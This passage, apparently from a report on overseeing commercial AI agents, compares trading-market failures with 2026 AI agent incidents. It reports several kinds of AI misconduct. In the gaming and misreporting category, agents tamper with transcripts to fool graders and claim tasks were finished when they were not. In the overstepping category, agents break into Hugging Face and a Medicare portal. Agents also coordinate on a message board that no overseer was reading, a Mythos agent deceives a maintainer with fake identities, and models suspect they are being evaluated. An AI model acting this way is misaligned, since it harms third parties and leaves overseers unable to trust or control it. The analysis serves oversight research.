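The problem disappears if the two campaigns don't affect each other and the total return is the sum of their returns. Agents that would each ask when acting alone then also ask when acting together. A firm could get closer to this by giving its purchasing agents separate budgets, so that one agent's van doesn't use up the money for another's.

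The courier firm could also take away an agent's option to act without permission. In the model, launching overrides the manager's kill switch. But if the firm's payment system requires approval to release money, an agent has to ask even if it would rather not. This works only for actions that the firm can block. It wouldn't stop two agents from rushing to make promises to suppliers before the manager had seen either proposal.

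This mathematical model has two agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, or it might let them mislead each other. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when there are several principals who want different things.

### A watcher too much like the watched

Developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If both run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a restraining agent misses 20% of bad deals and a firm adds a second agent that also misses 20%. Only 4% of bad deals get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 20% still get through if they always miss the same deals.

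Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and in two of Anthropic's experiments this led to bad outcomes. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed each other at the same time. In another experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and couldn't communicate, so none could persuade the others. They still all decided to send requests at high frequency, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

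Anderson argues that similar models can also fail at the same time. Many agents may read the same website or work in the same codebase, and something there could push all of them towards bad behaviour. If the restraining agent reads the same material, it could be affected just when the firm needs it. He recommends that monitors always run on a different model, ideally from a different family. That reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since even different models often give the same wrong answers.

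A restraining agent might also be more lenient with agents it regards as colleagues. During the fight over the server, a Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and noted in its trace that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Such concern is welcome in an agent that is tempted to use force, but it could be a weakness in a restraining agent, which sometimes has to cut off access. The experiment didn't test this, but a firm could do so quite easily. It could show the restraining agent the same bad deals twice, attributing them once to a copy of itself and once to an unrelated program, and compare how often it objected.

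Measured miss rates for AI monitors depend heavily on how researchers build the test, so a firm shouldn't rely on a figure from someone else's test.

### Agents that suspect a test

All of these experiments rely on agents behaving in a test as they would in real work, which is getting harder to believe. 凤凰网科技 reports that when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of the episodes of one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

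A model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. But when a model considers it so often, researchers have few other episodes for comparison. In a test with 500 episodes, a rate of 96% would leave only 20 in which the model didn't raise the question. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, its true failure rate in such episodes could be as high as 14%.

Anthropic has studied whether suspecting a test affects what models do. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored the results. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the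 awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

An agent that suspects a test might behave better or worse than it would in real use. A restraining agent might inspect every deal with unusual care, so the firm would overestimate how many bad deals the agent would normally catch. A negotiating agent might take more risks because it thinks no real money is involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting in a cybersecurity evaluation were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

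Telling agents about a monitor also changes what the monitor can see. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a program was monitoring them. A firm might therefore prefer not to mention the restraining agent in the negotiator's instructions, although it may still have to tell its counterparties.

The firm can avoid some of these problems by trying out a restraining agent on live negotiations. For the first few months, the restraining agent would only record which deals it would have stopped, and people would later compare its list with the findings of an audit. Since the deals are real, nothing in them should suggest a test. But bad deals are rare, so people would have to read a great many negotiations to find enough for the comparison.

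## Evidence from markets that trade faster than people can react

Stock and futures exchanges have decades of records of machines trading with each other for real money under regulators' supervision. The programs send orders to buy or sell a fixed quantity, usually at a stated price, rather than negotiating in sentences. An order can become a binding trade in well under a thousandth of a second. Because the exchanges keep nearly complete logs, their worst failures show how much oversight can achieve when the records are good but people are far too slow to react.

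### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes and quickly regained most of the loss (Los Angeles Times, 2010). Staff from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, reconstructed what happened. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes much of their account, which centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

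| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders trade nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade another 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
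| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture's shares, worth about $40 earlier that day, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Officials later confirmed that the seller was Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one had taken five hours, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

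High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Together they rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to each other. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. It raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the mutual fund's program sold faster as volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders doubled that volume by trading with each other, it would aim to sell 3,600.

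By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, the last six of them in five milliseconds. A person needs about 250 milliseconds just to react to a signal.

Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading for five seconds. Many traders had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so each sale could trigger the next. The software paused trading whenever it found a chain of stop orders that would move the price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then matched the waiting orders at a single price, as it does at the start of each day.

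A person can't work out what the 500 companies are worth in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by interrupting the automatic selling and letting buyers, many of them other programs, place new orders. It's hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused, because we don't know what would have happened without it.

No pause in share trading covered every exchange. According to CME Group, when the New York Stock Exchange suspended its normal automatic trading in Accenture and other companies, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

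### Five months to explain the crash

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), the regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their full report on 30 September, nearly five months after it. They could legally demand data, and the E-mini traded on a single exchange that logged every order, so an investigator with less data should expect to take longer.

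Their report focused on the mutual fund's sale, but the causes remained in dispute. The Los Angeles Times described computerised traders that panicked and stopped trading. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before it, and found that the busiest fast traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour in each of these programs would probably have missed the danger, which came from the combination of their ordinary behaviour and the sale. NexusFi, a website for traders, relays a rival account by the data company Nanex, in which the crash really began at 2:42:44, when one or more large fast traders reached their limits and started selling.

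In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. He pleaded guilty the next year to wire fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that many people seemed to want to sell. He switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the crash, and economists still disagree about how much it contributed. The 2010 report didn't mention him, although his orders were in the exchange's records.

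Each of those orders was valid and correctly formatted. The deception was visible only in the pattern of the thousands of orders he placed, moved and cancelled. The seller's agent uses a similar deception when it writes "another buyer is coming at four", but a single bluff leaves no such pattern. An overseer could look for a pattern across the seller's negotiations by checking how often the other buyer turned out to exist.

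### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter this feature used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the feature.

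In July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on the old feature. When customers' orders arrived with that flag, the eighth server ran the old feature without a working counter and kept sending orders. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

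Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the old feature, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

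The engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, which made those servers run the old feature too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but no software enforced it. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within a second. One of Knight's trading groups already shut down certain strategies automatically when they exceeded their limits, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

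The loss averaged about $10 million a minute and nearly bankrupted Knight. The SEC also fined the company $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders. An audit protects later deals only if the firm also looks for similar faults elsewhere.

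### Halts, limits and kill switches

Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each share within a price band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. A one-cent trade in Accenture is therefore no longer possible during normal trading. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes, so orders can't be filled on another exchange. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%.

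The CME's current safeguards also react to how fast prices move. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, the software responds when a price moves by more than a set amount within a set time. It can either cancel certain incoming orders and leave the market open, or suspend trading in the contract.

Halts can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Many of them were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they couldn't trade all the shares in it.

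Pre-trade limits act before an order reaches the exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, that have an obviously wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied, but the staff had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison wouldn't have required any knowledge of the fault.

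A kill switch stops a program from sending new orders and cancels those that haven't executed. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It can't reverse completed trades, so how much loss it prevents depends on how soon someone uses it. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. That is still a large loss, and an automatic limit could have stopped the problem in its first second. Stopping after five minutes would also have required someone willing to disconnect a router that carried roughly 1% or more of the country's share trading before knowing what was wrong.

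### Clocks and the US audit trail

Investigators can work out the order of trades on different exchanges only if the clocks that timestamped them agree. In November 2026, the SEC proposed requiring firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, check them during the day and retain the clock records for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, 20 times as long as the final six-point fall in the E-mini took. EU rules are stricter for high-frequency traders, whose clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of official time.

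Combining the records took far longer. In 2010, US regulators had several audit trails, and matching records between them was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single Consolidated Audit Trail less than three weeks after the Flash Crash and adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges didn't finish the system until July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The system lets regulators follow an order from one exchange to another.

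In 2016, the SEC estimated that the consolidated audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, partly because the plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year and the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. By then, the industry had spent over $500 million on building it, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

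The trail is cheap per event, though. Dividing the original 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events. At that price, recording the 20 million messages that a platform with a million negotiations might produce each day would cost about $32. Free text takes up more space and is harder to organise than orders in a standard format, so the real cost would be higher, but it would still be tiny compared with paying 10,400 people to read the messages.

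Privacy concerns have also reduced what the Consolidated Audit Trail contains. Brokers no longer report customers' names, addresses or years of birth to it, so regulators must use an older system to identify who was behind an order. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the American Securities Association, which had campaigned against collecting such data, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A marketplace for AI agents would face the same difficulty, since the records that help an auditor most would also show what every participant was willing to pay.

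The trail's future is now uncertain. A federal court rejected its funding plan in July 2025 but put the ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC's changes in March 2026 allow the exchanges to delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The changes also helped reduce the budget, which was about $156 million for 2026. In November, the SEC proposed taking over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and asking Congress to fund it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

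A three-year limit is short, given that prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao. The trail wouldn't have contained his orders anyway, because it covers shares and options but not futures such as the E-mini, the market where the crash began.

The EU puts more of the record-keeping on individual firms. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. Firms must also identify the algorithm that made an investment decision or executed a trade, and a regulator can ask them to describe its strategy and limits. These rules make it easier to trace an odd trading pattern to a particular program. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require each log to include the model, its version and the instructions it had at the time.

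### Making speed matter less

When several orders have the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest one first. When E-mini S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, programs race to buy related shares near New York before sellers there can raise their prices. The program whose order arrives first takes the profit, even if it wins by a microsecond, so firms spend heavily on faster equipment.

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing the race to trade first with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose one program is a millisecond faster than its rival. With auctions every tenth of a second, its speed helps only if news arrives during the one millisecond when it can still make the next auction and its rival can't, which is 1% of the time. Otherwise,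 both orders enter the same auction and the one with the better price wins.

Budish and two other economists, Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill, later measured these races using messages from the London Stock Exchange. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares, and attributed around a fifth of trading volume to them. They estimated that removing the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Batch auctions could achieve that reduction if they worked as intended, but the study did not test whether they do.

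A laboratory experiment by Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas supports the idea. Participants spent less on speed and paid less to trade in batch auctions than in continuous trading. Evidence from large markets is more limited. Many exchanges open and close the day with an auction, and the CME's five-second pause ended with one, but few use auctions for regular trading during the day. The Taiwan Stock Exchange did for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020.

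The idea might suit negotiations between agents better than share trading, because hardly anyone needs to buy a van within a second. A marketplace could collect offers on each van for an hour, then choose among them. The courier firm would gain nothing from a faster agent, and its overseer would have an hour to catch a mistaken offer. But an auction wouldn't remove the advantage of a better bargaining model, and it wouldn't help when two agents privately negotiate terms that nobody else has bid on.

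### German petrol stations

None of these safeguards would detect prices that are consistently slightly too high. The best field evidence on that problem comes from Germany, where petrol stations often change prices several times a day and a public authority collects the changes. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many stations adopted.

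Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first had to infer which stations used pricing software, because nobody had published that information. They looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly and stayed different. For example, a station might change its price four times a day until May 2017 and nine times a day afterwards. A statistical test tries each possible dividing date, picks the one that best separates the two patterns and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The researchers applied this test to signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available.

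The researchers then had to separate the effect of the software from the reasons stations bought it. A station might adopt it because local competition was already changing, and that change could raise margins by itself. So they used decisions by each brand's headquarters, because a station is more likely to get the software when its brand adopts it widely, whatever is happening in the station's town.

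Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose 28% when both stations adopted, and found no change when only one did.

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasting alone, which should have benefited stations without competitors too. The result fits the laboratory experiments in which pricing agents learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software and when, and they couldn't rerun the market with a different program. If two rivals bought from the same supplier, the higher margins could also come from something the supplier built into both products.

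The researchers said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or the petrol brands. An auditor who read every e-mail between two stations might have found nothing. Drivers would hardly notice either, because if a station earned a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase in that margin would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The harm became visible only in several years of prices from thousands of stations, including stations without competitors as a comparison.

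A marketplace operator could run the same kind of study on its agents, but a single buyer would rarely have enough data. The operator could also avoid the hardest step by requiring sellers to record when they change their pricing software. This would be little burden to sellers and wouldn't reveal how the software works.

### How far the lessons carry over

Agents that bargain in sentences are slow compared with trading on an exchange. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a negotiation of 20 messages of 80 tokens each takes at least 16 seconds. A person can't read that fast, but another program would have most of a second to check each message, whereas a check in a fast market may have only microseconds. For now, such agents are more likely to repeat what happened at Knight over 45 minutes than what happened in the E-mini in five milliseconds.

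Of the safeguards used in fast markets, limits checked before a commitment is made carry over best to negotiations between AI agents. Knight needed a program to check its trades against the orders it had been given, and a firm whose agents accept three vans when it asked for one needs the same kind of check. Payments and signed orders are easy to count, but a promise of repeat business in the middle of a paragraph is harder, so somebody has to decide which sentences create an obligation before a program can limit those obligations.

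A price band needs a recent price for the same item, which the E-mini's thousands of identical trades provide but which may not exist for a used van with a dented door. A firm could halt its agents on other signals, such as a week's normal spending in one hour or a sudden rise in the share of deals that close at the limit. The halt would have to cover every route an agent can use. Otherwise, the agent could move from the marketplace to e-mail, just as orders for Accenture moved to other exchanges.

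Even a halt that covers everything works only if someone is willing to trade when it ends. The E-mini recovered because some traders were willing to buy after the five-second pause. If most buyers' agents run on the same model and have all decided to stop buying, they may decide the same again after a pause.

Kill switches are also less reliable outside an exchange. An exchange has a record of every open order and can cancel them immediately. If the courier firm switches off its agent after the agent has written "we'll take it at $10,600 if the inspection is fine", the seller can still accept. The firm would have to find every open offer in its logs and withdraw each one in writing. It could make this easier by having its agent put an expiry time on every offer.

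The largest difference between these markets and open bargaining may be how easily regulators can identify who is responsible. Orders reach US exchanges through registered brokers, which regulators can inspect, fine or exclude, and the SEC could hold Knight responsible without proving what anyone had intended. In open bargaining, a seller's agent may reach the courier firm without going through any such gatekeeper. Most deals eventually need a payment provider, which could fill part of this role by refusing agents whose principals it can't identify. But the provider would see only the payment and not the conversation, so an investigator would still have to ask each firm for its logs, which it may not have kept.

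## Evidence from investigations of AI agent incidents

In 2026, investigators had to reconstruct several AI agent incidents from whatever logs the organisations involved had kept. In each incident, agents used channels nobody had meant them to use or went beyond their assigned tasks. None was a commercial negotiation, but the investigations show how well an audit can establish what a large group of agents did, and how long it takes.

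### Ten weeks of messages at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

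| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on an earlier board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using that board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 to 6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
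| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, but ten weeks after the first message. The people who led the response to the July outage didn't know about the board or see why it mattered. Their rebuild wiped it by accident, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI's own account describes an arguably worse failure, because its staff had seen the board twice and the knowledge never reached the people who needed it. This closely resembles the ignored e-mails at Knight Capital.

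OpenAI wasn't running its programs for monitoring reasoning traces on these tests. Anderson says the monitoring was intentionally disabled, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company hadn't extended such safeguards to all its internal evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitors would work in a different one.

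For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue in June would have needed a reason to do so. The rule suits an attack that takes days, but it would be too slow for a failure like Knight's.

The case was eventually solved with records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered agent actions. Hugging Face had this evidence without depending on OpenAI's logs or OpenAI's willingness to share them.

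### How much METR could verify

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The report on the Flash Crash took much longer, but the US regulators who wrote it had been free to choose what to investigate. METR answered seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI had set, from 26 June to 13 July. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded.

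OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says it disclosed every important redaction. Its only payment was about $400,000 in free computing credits. However, it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Auditors who need a company's invitation will usually face the same pressure.

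The researchers worked mainly from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied around 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack unfolded, but not how many agents did something else. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, some of which were also in the first set.

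METR used the messages to check how complete its transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that gaps in those transcripts reduced coverage to a little over 90%. A marketplace auditor could check agents' logs in the same way, by tracing offers that buyers received back to the logs of the agents that sent them.

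Agents had also altered the record of a command or its result in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

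The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and often wrote in it exactly what they planned to fake. So in this case the reasoning traces were sometimes better evidence than the record of actions, although agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might have been less candid. A firm that has a restraining agent read its negotiator's log should make sure the negotiator can't alter the system that writes the log.

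The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much.

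Making the record understandable to people was harder here than achieving the other three properties of a good record. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. They missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets.

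The analysis agents could also be too sympathetic to the agents they studied. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. By that reasoning, price-fixing would be acceptable if all the sellers agreed to it. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people couldn't have done the work in the time available.

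### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much faster discovery during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By Anderson's dates, AISI disclosed the incident a week later.

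AISI investigated itself, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. Of 122 runs, 10 included actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is about 21% of the model's runs, but most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so treating 21% as a general failure rate would be a mistake.

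In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure a maintainer. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, which would have misled anyone who read only the edited versions. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere. It planned an independent review by METR. Stopping the agents had taken an hour, but explaining why Mythos 5 had acted as it did took almost three months, until AISI published a follow-up on 23 October.

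The institute paused its riskiest tests and changed how it runs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute could resume most testing that week. It had introduced monitoring that works while a test is running and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had also tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of granting by default. AISI also began to audit past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Most of these changes act before or during a run, which suggests that the institute no longer considers a good audit after the run sufficient.

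### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The Australian government learned of an AI agent incident from OpenAI, whose agent caused it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after that.

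Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but this is reassuring only if OpenAI's records of the agent's actions are complete. The portal's access logs, if they go back far enough, would be a better check because OpenAI doesn't control them.

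The extent of the breach was also uncertain when Albanese spoke. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces who knew what, and when, through people's emails and texts, which reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

The access happened eight days before the start of the period OpenAI set for METR. An outside investigator can work carefully within the agreed dates and still have no chance of finding a related event from the week before. A marketplace that let sellers choose which weeks to open to an auditor would have the same weakness.

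### When an agent reports its own work

An agent's summary of what it has done can be wrong. This is a risk for busy overseers, who will be tempted to rely on the summary because it is much easier to read than a transcript. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases from the study, and in several of them agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

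In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After more requests, it disabled its local email program, which cut off its own access to email, and announced that it had reset the account. It hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

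The researchers could discover this because they checked the system as well as the agent's account. The agent's memory would have been a poor second source because the agent could edit its own memory and instruction files. A false entry would look the same as a true one, and the agent might rely on it the next day.

*Agents of Chaos* can't show how often agents file false reports, because the researchers were looking for failures, gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored the software's own security advice. But an agent needs no motive to file a false report, since it may treat a command it has sent as a task it has finished. The agents at OpenAI show that an agent can also have a motive.

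If the courier firm's agent reports that it has cancelled a second van, the firm should look for the seller's signed confirmation and check that no payment went out. The agent can still help by pointing to the relevant records, as long as somebody else produced them.

### What the investigations can't count

These cases reveal almost nothing about how common such incidents are, because they include only the ones that were discovered. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That would help, but the companies would still hold most of the records and decide what counted as an incident.

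The discovered cases also tend to be ones that caused disruption or unusual activity. The alerts at OpenAI came from suspicious network activity, an outage and unusual use of credentials, and the one at AISI came from strange outgoing traffic. An agent that reveals its principal's price limit in an ordinary message triggers none of these alerts, because the system stays up, the message goes to the right place and the payment is within the limit. Agents that bargain badly or collude could therefore go undiscovered for much longer than the agents in these incidents.

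The testing conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Some agents on the OpenAI board offered expertise in exchange for help, but they mostly had the same goal, which gave them more reason to trust each other than a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would have.

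### Messages that nobody was reading

The message board shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without a secret language. Many messages were in recognisable English, usually in capitals with underscores between the words. Their many abbreviations made them hard to follow without context, but a person could have seen at a glance that agents were talking to each other. A rule that messages must be readable would have achieved little, because no one was assigned to read them.

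Reading everything would have been difficult at roughly nine messages and files a minute, but a small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. When METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the storage area that held the board, they estimated that over 90% of the entries that weren't messages related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Opening three of those entries at random would almost certainly have turned up something wrong. Random audits often miss rare bad deals, but they work very well in places nobody has checked where nearly everything is bad.

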